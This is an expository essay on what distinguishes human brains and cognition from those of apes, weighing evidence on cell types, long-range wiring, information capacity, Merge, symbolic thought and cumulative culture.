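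The team matched the software's groups of cells across the five species and found 57 types that all five share. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had these types in much the same proportions and layers. The software found 151 groups in humans and 109 in chimpanzees, but this does not mean that humans have 42 extra types of cell, because the team took additional samples from layer 5 of the human cortex and the quality of the reference genomes differed between species.

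*Molecular and cellular evolution of the primate dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (Ma et al., 2022) analysed over 600,000 nuclei from humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. According to Neuroscience News' *What Makes the Human Brain Different?*, 109 cell types were common to all four species and five were not. One of the five, a type of microglia (the brain's immune cells), was present only in humans. Nenad Sestan, who led the study, suggests that this type may be a response to the human environment. Microglia also help to remove synapses, so a new type could affect the brain's wiring, but a comparison of gene activity cannot show whether it does.

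Neither study found a type of neuron unique to humans, but gene activity in the shared types differed between species. Ma and colleagues found that certain human interneurons, which mostly act on nearby neurons, make an enzyme needed to produce dopamine, whereas the same cells in other primates make a different signalling molecule. Jorstad and colleagues found that gene activity in chimpanzee neurons was more like that in gorilla neurons than in human neurons, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. Neurons therefore seem to have changed unusually fast in the human line. Many of the genes that differed affect synapses, so cells of the same type may connect or communicate differently in humans.

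Later research has weakened earlier claims that some neurons are unique to humans. Von Economo neurons are large cells with a long, thin body, found mainly in two areas linked to emotion and social behaviour. Constantin von Economo described them in humans in 1925 (Banovac, Sedmak and colleagues, *Von Economo Neurons*, 2021). By 2014, researchers had also found them in great apes, macaques, whales and elephants (Cauda, Geminiani and Vercelli, *Evolutionary appearance of von Economo’s neurons in the mammalian cerebral cortex*, 2014). Researchers then found them in cows, sheep, horses and other animals, which weakened the suggested link with large brains and complex social lives. Hodge, Miller and colleagues classify them as a regional variety of the neurons that send axons out of the cortex (*Transcriptomic evidence that von Economo neurons are regionally specialized extratelencephalic-projecting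 excitatory neurons*, 2020).

Rosehip neurons, inhibitory cells with large, bulb-shaped swellings on their axons, are a more recent candidate. *Neural cell diversity in the light of single-cell transcriptomics* says that they connect to the dendrites of pyramidal neurons in layer 3, where they may control signals in one small part of a dendrite without silencing the whole cell. Their discoverers examined brain tissue from two men, according to *Pandora's box*, and nobody had described such cells in rodents. Lancaster points out that the only comparison so far is with mice, so other primates may have them too. That seems likely, because the discoverers found rosehip neurons in the middle temporal gyrus, where Jorstad and colleagues later matched the cell types of five primates.

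### Wiring and learning rules

Long-range connections provide the best evidence for a new human architecture. The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of axons that curves from the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe and links areas involved in language. Diffusion MRI can trace such bundles in a living brain by detecting the movement of water, which moves more easily along axons than across them.

In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues used this method to compare humans, chimpanzees and macaques. A large branch of the arcuate fasciculus reached far into the human temporal lobe, including the middle temporal gyrus, but this branch was much smaller or absent in the other species. Jorstad and colleagues also describe the human middle temporal gyrus as larger than the chimpanzee's and better connected to other language areas.

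A bundle could reach a new place simply because the areas at its ends grew and moved apart. In 2020, Nicole Eichert and colleagues tested this by aligning the cortex of macaques, chimpanzees and humans according to how much myelin, the fatty coating of axons, each part contained. They then predicted where several bundles would end in humans if areas had only expanded and shifted. The predictions were accurate for other bundles but not for the arcuate fasciculus, whose connections in the temporal lobe must also have changed in some other way.

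Humans have a new wiring pattern if chimpanzees lack the branch entirely, but only an enlarged connection if chimpanzees have a thin version of it. Diffusion MRI cannot easily distinguish these cases, because it can miss thin bundles and confuse axons that cross.

The extra white matter that Donahue and colleagues found in the human prefrontal cortex is similarly ambiguous. They suggest it could contain more axons from distant regions or more connections within the prefrontal cortex. The axons could also be thicker or more branched. Thicker axons would carry signals faster without changing which areas connect.

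Less is known about local circuits. Interneurons make up about 2.5 times as large a share of cortical neurons in humans as in mice, and *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes an especially large increase in those that act on other interneurons. But Jorstad and colleagues found similar proportions of cell types in all the great apes they examined, so this increase probably happened before humans evolved. The known differences in learning rules also come from comparing humans with rodents, so they could be just as old.

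### Why a few genetic changes could alter a design

Even if the evidence for new wiring is uncertain, the small number of genetic changes does not mean that they could only have altered quantities, as an example from computer programming shows.

A deep neural network passes data through many layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Adding layers should never make a network worse in principle, because the extra ones could learn to pass the data on unchanged. But in 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images used to train it. They solved the problem with skip connections, which carry data around a small block of layers and add it to the block's output. If *x* is the input to a block and *F* is the transformation the block learns, the output changes from

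*y* = *F*(*x*)

to

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

A block can now pass data on unchanged by making *F*(*x*) zero, which is easier to learn than copying the input. Skip connections also help the training signal, which travels backwards through the network and is multiplied by each block's slope. That slope is now 1 + *F*′(*x*) instead of *F*′(*x*), so the signal can still pass when *F*′(*x*) is close to zero.

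Skip connections take only a few lines of code, but they change which parts of the network connect. With them, He's team trained a network of 152 layers. Skip connections made almost no difference in networks with 18 layers, where the error rate on a standard image test was about 28 percent with or without them. In networks with 34 layers, they reduced the error rate from 28.5 percent to 25 percent.

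A small change in wiring could have had a similar effect on the brain by making extra neurons more useful. Testing such a change in a mouse might show little, because the mouse brain could be too small to benefit.

The comparison with programming has limits. He's team knew what it wanted to achieve, whereas mutations are random, and most random edits to a program's structure would break it. But there is also a biological example. In 2017, Zirong Gu, Yutaka Yoshida and colleagues reported that newborn mice have direct connections from the motor cortex to the neurons that control muscles. Mice lose these connections as they grow, partly because of a protein called PlexinA1. Mutant mice without the protein kept the connections and were better at handling food. The gene for PlexinA1 is much less active in the corresponding part of the human motor cortex, possibly because of regulatory elements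 found only in higher primates.

Lowering the activity of one gene can therefore change the brain's wiring by preserving a connection that an adult animal would otherwise lack. Other primates have these motor connections too, so they do not explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. But HARs mostly altered the activity of genes they already controlled, and they could have changed human wiring in the same way if some of those genes direct axon growth.

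A small number of genetic changes probably could not have produced an elaborate new brain region that needed hundreds of separately evolved parts, unless the region reused parts that apes already had. But a single new connection between existing areas might need only one changed letter of DNA, which takes about 33 bits to specify.

### What genetics and anatomy can show together

Lists of mutations and comparisons of anatomy do not show which mutations, if any, caused a particular difference in the brain. The longer arcuate fasciculus, for instance, could result from a mutation that directs axons to a new target or from one that makes axons grow for longer. It might also develop partly because children practise speaking. To show that the human genome specifies a new circuit, researchers would have to make the human genetic change in an animal and then trace where its axons go.

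Jorstad and colleagues found some places to start. Depending on the comparison, 15 to 40 percent of the genes whose activity was distinctive in humans were near a HAR or a stretch of DNA that only humans have lost. Many of these genes affect synapses. A regulatory element does not necessarily control the genes near it, but researchers could make the human changes in macaques and trace the resulting connections with methods that are too invasive for apes. This is possible in mice, where tracing showed that those with *SRGAP2C* had extra connections from other parts of the cortex.

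Until researchers do such experiments, the failure to find a new circuit is weak evidence that there is none. The scans that Donahue and colleagues used divide the human brain into cubes 0.7 millimetres wide. The cortex has 16.3 billion neurons in 512 cubic centimetres of grey matter, or about 11,000 per cube on average, so the scans would miss a rearrangement among a few hundred. Sequencing RNA from single nuclei can distinguish individual cells, but it destroys their connections. Cell type does not fully reveal those connections, because two neurons of the same type can connect to different targets. Most samples come from adults, though wiring forms mainly before birth and in childhood. *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks*, a study of the infant prefrontal cortex, included tissue from only two infant chimpanzees.

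How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that humans have some new feature, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it if it exists. After a failed search, the probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the probability *p* that a new feature exists is 50 percent before a search. If a search that would find such a feature 90 percent of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to 9 percent. If the search would find it only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 44 percent. These numbers are invented, but the search for a common new type of neuron is probably closer to the first case, because two teams have each examined more than half a million nuclei in areas important for language and thought. The search for a new circuit made of familiar cells is closer to the second,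 because no method can yet trace such a circuit from cell to cell in an ape's brain.

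## Whether greater capacity suffices or a new mental operation was needed

Psychologists have looked for what distinguishes humans from apes in behaviour rather than anatomy. If humans have a mental operation that apes lack, apes should fail every task that requires it, however short and simple. If humans just remember more and learn faster, apes should manage short versions of a task and fail longer ones.

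### A general rise in information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), attribute human abilities to memory and learning in general. They define information capacity as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its systems per unit of time. In their view, a genetic increase in this capacity was enough to produce language, mathematics, complex tools and an understanding of other people's beliefs.

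They call the rival theories "silver bullets", because each attributes human intelligence to one special adaptation, such as grammar or social reasoning. An adaptation for grammar would not explain tools, and a separate adaptation for every ability could explain anything. Humans also do better at tasks that none of these adaptations covers, such as remembering pictures. The theory makes three predictions:

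1. Other species will have some success at abilities that supposedly only humans have.
2. Humans will outperform other species on basic tests of memory and learning.
3. A modest increase in capacity can make new kinds of behaviour possible.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right that humans differ from other primates in degree, but that in cognition, differences in degree lead to differences in kind.

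Cantlon and Piantadosi link the increase in capacity to a larger number of cortical neurons and denser packing. The number roughly doubled, but the density probably did not rise. Dividing Azevedo's human count and Collins's chimpanzee estimate by the grey-matter volumes that Donahue measured gives about 32 million neurons per cubic centimetre in humans and 55 million in chimpanzees. No one has shown, either, that doubling the neurons doubles the information a brain can handle.

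Plenty of evidence shows partial success in other species. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the third. Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tools but rarely use one tool to make another. However, an animal can pass the easy version of a test by a different method than people use, so partial success does not prove that the animal has a weaker form of the same ability.

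### Learning speed and memory

In an oddity task, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the one that differs from the other two. The objects keep changing, so it has to learn a rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi report how many trials different learners needed to reach 90 percent accuracy:

| Learners | Trials |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3–5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
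| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | still at chance after 4,800 |

Chimpanzees needed only about a third fewer trials than monkeys, while the younger children needed about an eleventh as many as chimpanzees. (Cantlon and Piantadosi write "one fifth" for the children, which does not match their own figures.) Their theory predicts this order, but neuron number would suggest that the first gap should be the larger one, because the number of cortical neurons grows proportionally more from macaques to chimpanzees than from chimpanzees to humans. The children came from a separate experiment and could already talk, so the word "different" may have given them much of the answer.

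Memory tests show similar gaps. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. Monkeys' memories of a recent item fade about three times as fast as people's, and pigeons' fade about three times as fast as monkeys'.

Chimpanzees do unusually well at one memory task, in which numerals flash briefly on a screen and the animal then has to touch their positions in order. After a year of practice, totaling about 10,000 trials, chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five numerals. With six, they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people. The result shows that an ape can hold at least five items in memory for a moment, but after so much practice it does not show that chimpanzees' memory equals ours without training.

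Other animals can also hold about as many items in memory as humans can. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, tested two crows on a task adapted from one for rhesus monkeys and estimated that crows and monkeys both hold about four items. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), people hold about four chunks, where a chunk is anything remembered as a single unit. The six letters of CATDOG make two chunks for a reader of English and six for anyone else. The human advantage may therefore lie in how much each chunk contains, how long it lasts and how quickly people form new ones.

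Language creates many of these chunks, which makes it hard to measure inborn capacity. The same paper describes the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with words only for one, two and many. They can match large sets of objects exactly while the objects are in view, but make mistakes when they rely on memory. Their brains are like anyone else's, so number words seem to extend what a person can remember. Having symbols could likewise cause part of the measured gap between humans and apes, rather than result from it.

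### A bonobo and a child with similar training

One study compared a bonobo and a child who had both learned, from the age of three months, to understand spoken English and to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. Over nine months when both were two years old, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

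The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could carry out requests it had never heard before and distinguish "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". It had trouble with requests that joined two things, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that its main difficulty was holding several things in mind at once.

The linguist Robert Truswell explains a similar failure differently. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* describes his analysis of Kanzi, a bonobo famous for understanding English, who struggled with sentences like "Fetch the tomato and the oil". Understanding this sentence requires grouping "the tomato and the oil" into one unit. Kanzi could tell "Put the tomato in the oil" from "Put some oil in the tomato", but that may require only attention to word order.

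Those examples are evidence against a simple memory limit. "Fetch the tomato and the oil" and "Put the tomato in the oil" each have six words and name one action and two things. If Kanzi understood one kind of sentence and not the other, the number of items can't be the reason. A defender of the capacity theory could reply that fetching two things requires planning two movements, which is an extra load.

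Kanzi's use of word order may also have been limited. *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether he and two macaques would use the order of events to interpret an unclear image, as people use earlier words to interpret an unclear word. It found no evidence that they did, although three animals are too few to settle the question.

### What a learner with room for three items can find

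Cantlon and Piantadosi use a small example to show how more memory could produce a new ability. Suppose a learner sees the sequence ABAB but can hold only three items. It might remember AB or ABA, neither of which shows AB repeating in full. ABA could also be the start of ABAC, or a finished pattern that reads the same in both directions. With room for a fourth item, the learner can see that AB has occurred twice and apply the same rule to new items, as in CDCD.

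They tested the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. If the program is shorter than the sequence, the model has found a pattern. In a simplified version, each item, instruction or number counts as one unit. Memorising ABAB takes four units, and the program "repeat AB 2" is no shorter. Memorising ABABAB takes six units, but "repeat AB 3" still takes four. The actual model found useful programs once it could use more than four or five items, whereas a learner below that limit can only memorise.

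The limit applies only to a learner that must hold the whole pattern in memory at once. A learner that can hold three items could move along the sequence and compare each item with the one two places back. In ABAB it would see ABA and then BAB, and in both the third item matches the first. If it kept count of these matches, it would discover a rule that also works for CDCD. Learning that B follows A and A follows B takes even less memory, but that rule would not apply to new items.

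So whether four places are necessary depends on how the learner works. The example also fits the evidence from animals poorly. Crows and monkeys hold about four items and chimpanzees can hold five, so if four were enough to discover abstract rules, these animals should find such rules much more easily than they do.

### The theorem about memory

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem from computer science that is more than 60 years old. It concerns machines that read a string of *n* symbols and decide whether it belongs to a certain set of strings, called a language. A machine can recognise the simplest languages, called regular languages, with a fixed number of internal states, however long the string is.

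Strings of repeated ABs form a regular language, because a machine with a fixed number of states can check them by storing only the last letter. Strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs do not form a regular language, because the machine would have to count the As, and no fixed number of states is enough for every possible count. Sentences placed inside other sentences pose a similar problem, because every subject needs its own verb.

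The theorem says that if a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, it can recognise only regular languages. The reason is roughly as follows:

1. With *s* bits of memory, the machine can be in about 2ˢ different conditions.
2. For each condition in which the machine reaches a given point in the string, the rest of the string determines what happens next. There are roughly 2^(2ˢ) possible patterns of such outcomes.
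3. If *s* is smaller than log log *n*, this number is smaller than *n*, so two points in the string must have the same pattern.
4. One can then cut out everything between those two points without changing the machine's answer.
5. Any string that seems to need more memory can therefore be shortened until it doesn't, so the machine never needs more than a fixed amount.

Memory that grows more slowly than log log *n* is therefore no more useful than fixed memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as proof that a small increase in memory can cause a jump in ability.

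But the theorem is about how memory grows as strings get longer without limit, and a brain's memory does not grow with the length of a sentence. Every brain has a finite number of states, so by this standard humans, chimpanzees and mice are all limited to regular languages. All these animals also have far more memory than the threshold for any real input. With logarithms to base 2, log log *n* is 2 bits for a string of 16 symbols and 4 bits for one of 65,536.

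Extra memory improves a finite machine steadily, with no special jump at any particular size. A counter with 3 bits can distinguish 8 numbers, and each further bit doubles the range. People show a gradual limit of this sort too. Most can't follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", and *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* reports that this nesting of clauses stops at three levels even in writing.

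The theorem might apply to a person with an endless supply of paper, because their memory can grow with the problem. But a theorem about the amount of memory does not explain why people can use the paper to carry out a procedure and chimpanzees cannot, which is then the important question.

### The dispute over sequences

*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments in which animals of 14 species had to tell short sequences apart. In one, pigeons had to respond to a light of one colour followed by another (AB) but not to AA, BB or BA. They reached 85 percent accuracy after 1,000 trials per sequence, while people given the same task passed 95 percent within 25. In another, macaques reached 70 percent after 400 trials per sequence, and people reached 90 percent after 30.

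Cantlon and Piantadosi cite this review as evidence for greater human capacity. Ghirlanda and colleagues themselves think that animals remember sequences in a different way. In their model, each stimulus *S* leaves a trace of strength *m*. The trace strengthens while the stimulus is present and fades afterwards:

d*m*/d*t* = *r*₁(1 − *m*) while *S* is present

d*m*/d*t* = −*r*₂*m* while *S* is absent

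The animal remembers only how strong each trace is, not the order of events. Suppose that a trace gains three quarters of the strength it still lacks each time its stimulus appears, and loses half its strength while the other stimulus is on. At the end of each sequence, the traces are:

| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0 |
| AA | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
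| A alone | 0.75 | 0 | 0.84 |
| BA | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| BB | 0 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The distance is √((difference in A)² + (difference in B)²), and two sequences should be harder to tell apart when the distance between them is smaller. Animals do find AB easiest to distinguish from AA, harder from BA, and hardest from BB. Across 68 sets of results, the model's average error was 5.9 percent. People learned all three distinctions at about the same speed, as expected if they stored the order itself.

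These results are hard to reconcile with the capacity theory. AB has only two items, well within the limit of about four that researchers have measured in monkeys and crows. Ghirlanda and colleagues also found no clear difference in learning speed among the animal species they compared. If learning the task depended on general capacity, species with more cortical neurons should have learned faster.

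The two explanations may still be compatible. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) describes the argument that storing exact order is demanding because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Ten stimuli can form 100 sequences of two and 100,000 sequences of five. Perhaps only a very large brain could support a memory that distinguishes them, so greater capacity could have made a new kind of memory worthwhile.

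Animals may also do badly because they do not realise that order matters. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which participants can see why order matters. An experimenter puts two things, one after the other, into an upright tube on a box. A paper towel followed by a reward (AB) leaves the reward resting on the towel, where the participant can get it. With any other sequence, the reward falls into the box or there is no reward. In a second version of the task, the participant sees the same actions, but the reward comes from a separate container, so the order predicts the reward without causing it.

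Adults chose correctly in 81 percent of trials when the order caused the outcome and in 69 percent when it did not. Children aged 3 to 11 scored 78 and 52 percent, and only the 11-year-olds did about as well without the causal link as with it. No chimpanzee learned the task within the planned 300 trials, but one that had seen the causal version succeeded after 324. Reindl and colleagues contrast this with *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023), in which bonobos failed to learn an arbitrary version within 2,400 trials.

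Lind, Wartel and colleagues reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* (2025) that one success among 13 chimpanzees is poor evidence against a human advantage in remembering order. They are right about the chimpanzees. None finished the version without the causal link, so the experiment cannot show that the link helped them. But the children's results are a serious problem for the view that such tasks test only memory, since ten-year-olds can certainly remember two events in order.

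This exchange comes closest to a published debate about Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory. Reindl and colleagues list a general increase in information capacity as one possible explanation of the remaining gap, along with a special memory for sequences and a special tendency to look for patterns in them.

### Merge and the single mutation

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that language depends on one operation, which they call Merge. Merge combines two elements into a new unit. For example, it combines "ate" and "marshmallows" into {ate, marshmallows}, then combines that unit with "Wendy" to form {Wendy, {ate, marshmallows}}. Because Merge can apply to its own output, it can build an unlimited number of sentences.

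The best evidence for Merge is that people interpret sentences by their structure even when word order suggests something else. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", "instinctively" modifies "swim", although "fly" is closer. Children seem to grasp this without being taught. Remembering longer strings of words would not by itself let a listener work out which words belong together. Berwick and Chomsky also think that Merge cannot exist in part, because a mind either can or cannot combine the results of its earlier combinations.

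Experiments suggest that humans are not the only animals that can group items. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe one in which Amazonian and American adults and American children learned sequences of symbols that fit both a nested pattern and a simple order. The adults and children tended to apply the nested pattern to new items. Macaques did so only after extra training, and crows did at least as well as macaques. Among the children, working memory predicted who used the nested pattern. But a few nested symbols are much simpler than a sentence, and animals may solve such tasks in other ways.

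Language may also owe some of its structure to limits on memory. The phrase "a cat with a dog" has a separate word for each animal, but a language could instead have one word for both heads and another for both bodies. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (2025) derives the familiar arrangement from a general limit on processing sequences, without assuming a special adaptation for grammar. Such a limit explains why languages divide meanings as they do, but not why only humans have languages of this kind.

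Berwick and Chomsky also argue from evolution that a single mutation must have produced Merge. They believe that Merge appeared in modern humans within about 100,000 years, which they consider too short for several mutations to spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) accepted these assumptions for the sake of argument and calculated what followed from them.

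A mutation has to occur and then spread through the population. Let *s* be its advantage, so that carriers have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others. In a population of thousands, the chance that a single new mutation spreads to everyone is approximately

1 − *e*^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

The chance of spreading is 49 percent for a mutation that doubles the number of offspring (*s* = 1) and 9 percent for one that increases it by a tenth (*s* = 0.1). But very helpful mutations are extremely rare. De Boer and colleagues assumed that the frequency of beneficial mutations falls with the size of the benefit as *e*^(−30*s*). Under this assumption, the more helpful mutation is about five times as likely to spread but about 500 billion times less likely to occur.

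Several smaller steps are therefore much more likely to produce the same total advantage. On these assumptions, the average successful mutation adds about 7 percent, so a total of *s* = 1 would take roughly 15 of them, and several can spread at once.

The figure of 30 comes from experiments on viruses, which gave estimates from 37 to 53. De Boer and colleagues chose a lower value to avoid a bias against large mutations, and no one knows how well it fits humans. The model also measures a mutation's benefit, not how much it changes the mind. A single mutation could have made Merge possible yet been only slightly useful at first, perhaps because people had few words to combine. The calculation refutes the claim that time was too short for several mutations, but it does not rule out Merge.

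Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that an indivisible operation need not have come from a single mutation. A skip connection, for instance, is a single, simple operation, but it helps only neural networks that already have many layers. Merge might similarly have depended on earlier changes in memory or attention, each with its own genetic basis.

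### Relations, symbols and shapes

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that other animals notice visible relations but cannot reason about relations in the abstract. A chimpanzee may notice that two cups are identical. It is much harder to see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, because the two pairs share a relation but do not look alike.

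*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) supports a modern version of this theory with computer simulations. It attributes the human difference to the ability to tie several things to their roles at once and then map one set of relations onto another. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same two animals and the same two roles. They differ in which animal has which role, and with two possibilities that is only one bit of information. A mind could have room for all four elements and still lack a way to keep them correctly paired.

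Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match one relation to another. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that a token lets the animal treat a pair of objects as a single item, which leaves less to remember. This explanation is plausible, but the result also fits the theory that abstract reasoning requires symbols. Some crows and apes pass simple versions of the task without tokens. Penn and colleagues consider these tests inconclusive because an animal can pass by responding to how varied a display looks, while ignoring the relation between its parts.

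Studies of people provide better support for the capacity theory. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations at once explained 80 percent of the age-related differences in understanding that someone else can have a false belief. Adults under a heavy memory load also begin to match analogies by their objects instead of their relations. Abstract reasoning in people therefore depends on capacity. But people already have whatever mental operation the reasoning requires, so these results cannot show that enough capacity would create that operation in an ape.

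Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues argue in *Symbols and Mental Programs* (2022) that only humans compress what they perceive into symbols and combine these like the instructions of a program. Their most persuasive evidence comes from a task in which people look for the odd one out among several four-sided figures. People, including preschool children and adults in Namibia with little schooling, do much better with squares and rectangles than with irregular figures. Baboons trained on the same kind of task showed no such advantage.

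All the figures have four sides and four corners, so the baboons had no more to remember with a square than with an irregular shape. If they lacked only capacity, they should still have found regular figures easier. Cantlon and Piantadosi's best answer is that discovering a short description, such as "four equal sides and four right angles", takes memory. That may be true, but nobody has measured how much memory this takes.

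Symbols also work in both directions. A child who learns to say "dog" on seeing a dog will usually look for a dog on hearing the word. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (2025) treats this reversal as an ability that may be specific to humans. Holding a picture and a word in memory takes the same capacity in either direction, so limited memory would not easily explain a failure to reverse the link. The study also points to the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that is larger in humans, but its size does not show that it makes reversal possible.

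### An experiment with equal memory loads

Most comparisons of humans and apes change the memory load and the kind of reasoning together. An experiment could separate them by giving both species tasks that are equally hard to remember. Hahn and Rose (2020), in *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition*, recommend working memory for comparing species because simple tests of it can be adapted to many animals. The experiment might run as follows:

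1. Measure how many unfamiliar shapes each chimpanzee and each person can remember in order, and for how long.
2. Have the people repeat a nonsense syllable throughout, so that they cannot easily name the shapes.
3. Pair chimpanzees with young children, or with adults under an extra memory load, who have the same span.
4. Teach each pair to recognise particular sequences of four shapes, and separately to recognise a pattern such as ABBA.
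5. Test the pattern with shapes they have never seen, such as CDDC.

If capacity is all that matters, the human and chimpanzee in each matched pair should learn both tasks at similar speeds and make similar mistakes. If humans have an extra operation, the chimpanzees should keep up at remembering particular sequences but fall behind at applying the pattern to new shapes.

Lind and colleagues suggest a simpler comparison for memory of order, in which each animal learns to tell AB from A, from BA and from B. With the numbers in the earlier example, the trace of AB lies 0.84 from that of A, 0.53 from that of BA and 0.38 from that of B. The three tasks should therefore become steadily harder for an animal that relies on traces, but be about equally hard for one that stores the order. Because the test compares each animal with itself, a species that learns slowly in general is at no disadvantage.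 If the tasks became more equal in difficulty from monkeys to apes to humans, that would favour a gradual change, whereas equal difficulty only in humans would favour a new kind of memory.

Both experiments would need to show that the animals understood the task and were trying. Cantlon and Piantadosi recommend checking how many mistakes an animal still makes once it has stopped improving, since frequent mistakes at that point suggest boredom. The children in Reindl's study could remember enough for the task but still failed when nothing showed them that order mattered. A chimpanzee's failure would mean little unless the same animal had first succeeded at a task where it could see why the order mattered.

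## Culture as an alternative source of human ability

Joseph Henrich, Michael Muthukrishna and others attribute most of human ability to cumulative culture, which is knowledge that grows because each generation learns from the last and adds to it. In their view, a person who had to work everything out alone would not be especially clever. Theories of greater capacity or a new mental operation instead place the source of human ability inside the individual brain.

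### What a person can do alone

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that inventions do not come mainly from exceptional brainpower. Calculus, the telephone and the radio were each invented independently by several people, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating. Culture also supplies tools for thinking, such as fractions and counting systems, that few people could invent for themselves.

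Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* describes another of Henrich's arguments, based on European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. They often could not find food or make suitable clothes, although local people had lived there comfortably for thousands of years. In 1861, for example, Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to make safe, but had probably prepared it wrongly. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

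Such cases show how much human survival depends on knowledge passed down from earlier generations, but not that an ape with access to the same knowledge would do as well as King did.

Groups of people with the same kind of brain also differ in how much they invent. Harvard Magazine reports that larger, more populous Pacific islands had more sophisticated fishing tools. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, which found that people with the same surname produced more patents in counties with a greater variety of surnames. But differences between human societies cannot explain why apes have no comparable technology.

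### The same tests for children and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared the cultural account with the idea that humans have more general intelligence. If humans have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from others, children at some age should be far ahead of apes on social tasks but not on tasks about the physical world.

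The team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, choosing a tool that works, copying a solution and following someone's gaze. The percentages of correct responses were:

| Skill | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
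|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Physical average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **Social average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Tomasello and Moll (2010) consider these results incompatible with the view that humans just have "more cerebral horsepower". They add that the scores showed no general factor of intelligence across all the tasks.

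The averages make the contrast look clearer than it was. Children and chimpanzees tied on causes and tools only because of one trial, in which 74 percent of chimpanzees but only 23 percent of children managed to reach a reward with a stick. On the other three tasks in that group, children averaged 80 percent and chimpanzees 63 percent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may have a special understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

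The test of learning by watching also had only three trials, yet it accounted for about two thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, an experimenter showed participants how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children copied her, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube. On the other social skills, children led chimpanzees by an average of 20 percentage points, which is still substantial but about half the overall social gap.

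### Age, cages and human testers

Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose children at an age when their physical skills roughly matched those of chimpanzees. The similar scores on physical tasks therefore partly reflect that choice, and the children's much higher scores on social tasks at that age are more informative.

Wobber et al. (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children aged two to four with more than 40 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children did about as well as the apes on physical tasks and better on social ones. By four, the children were ahead on both, while the apes' physical scores had not improved.

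Children may have used their early social skills to learn about the physical world from other people, or they may have a general advantage that takes longer to appear on physical tasks. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the four-year-olds had more developed brains and had also spent two more years around other people.

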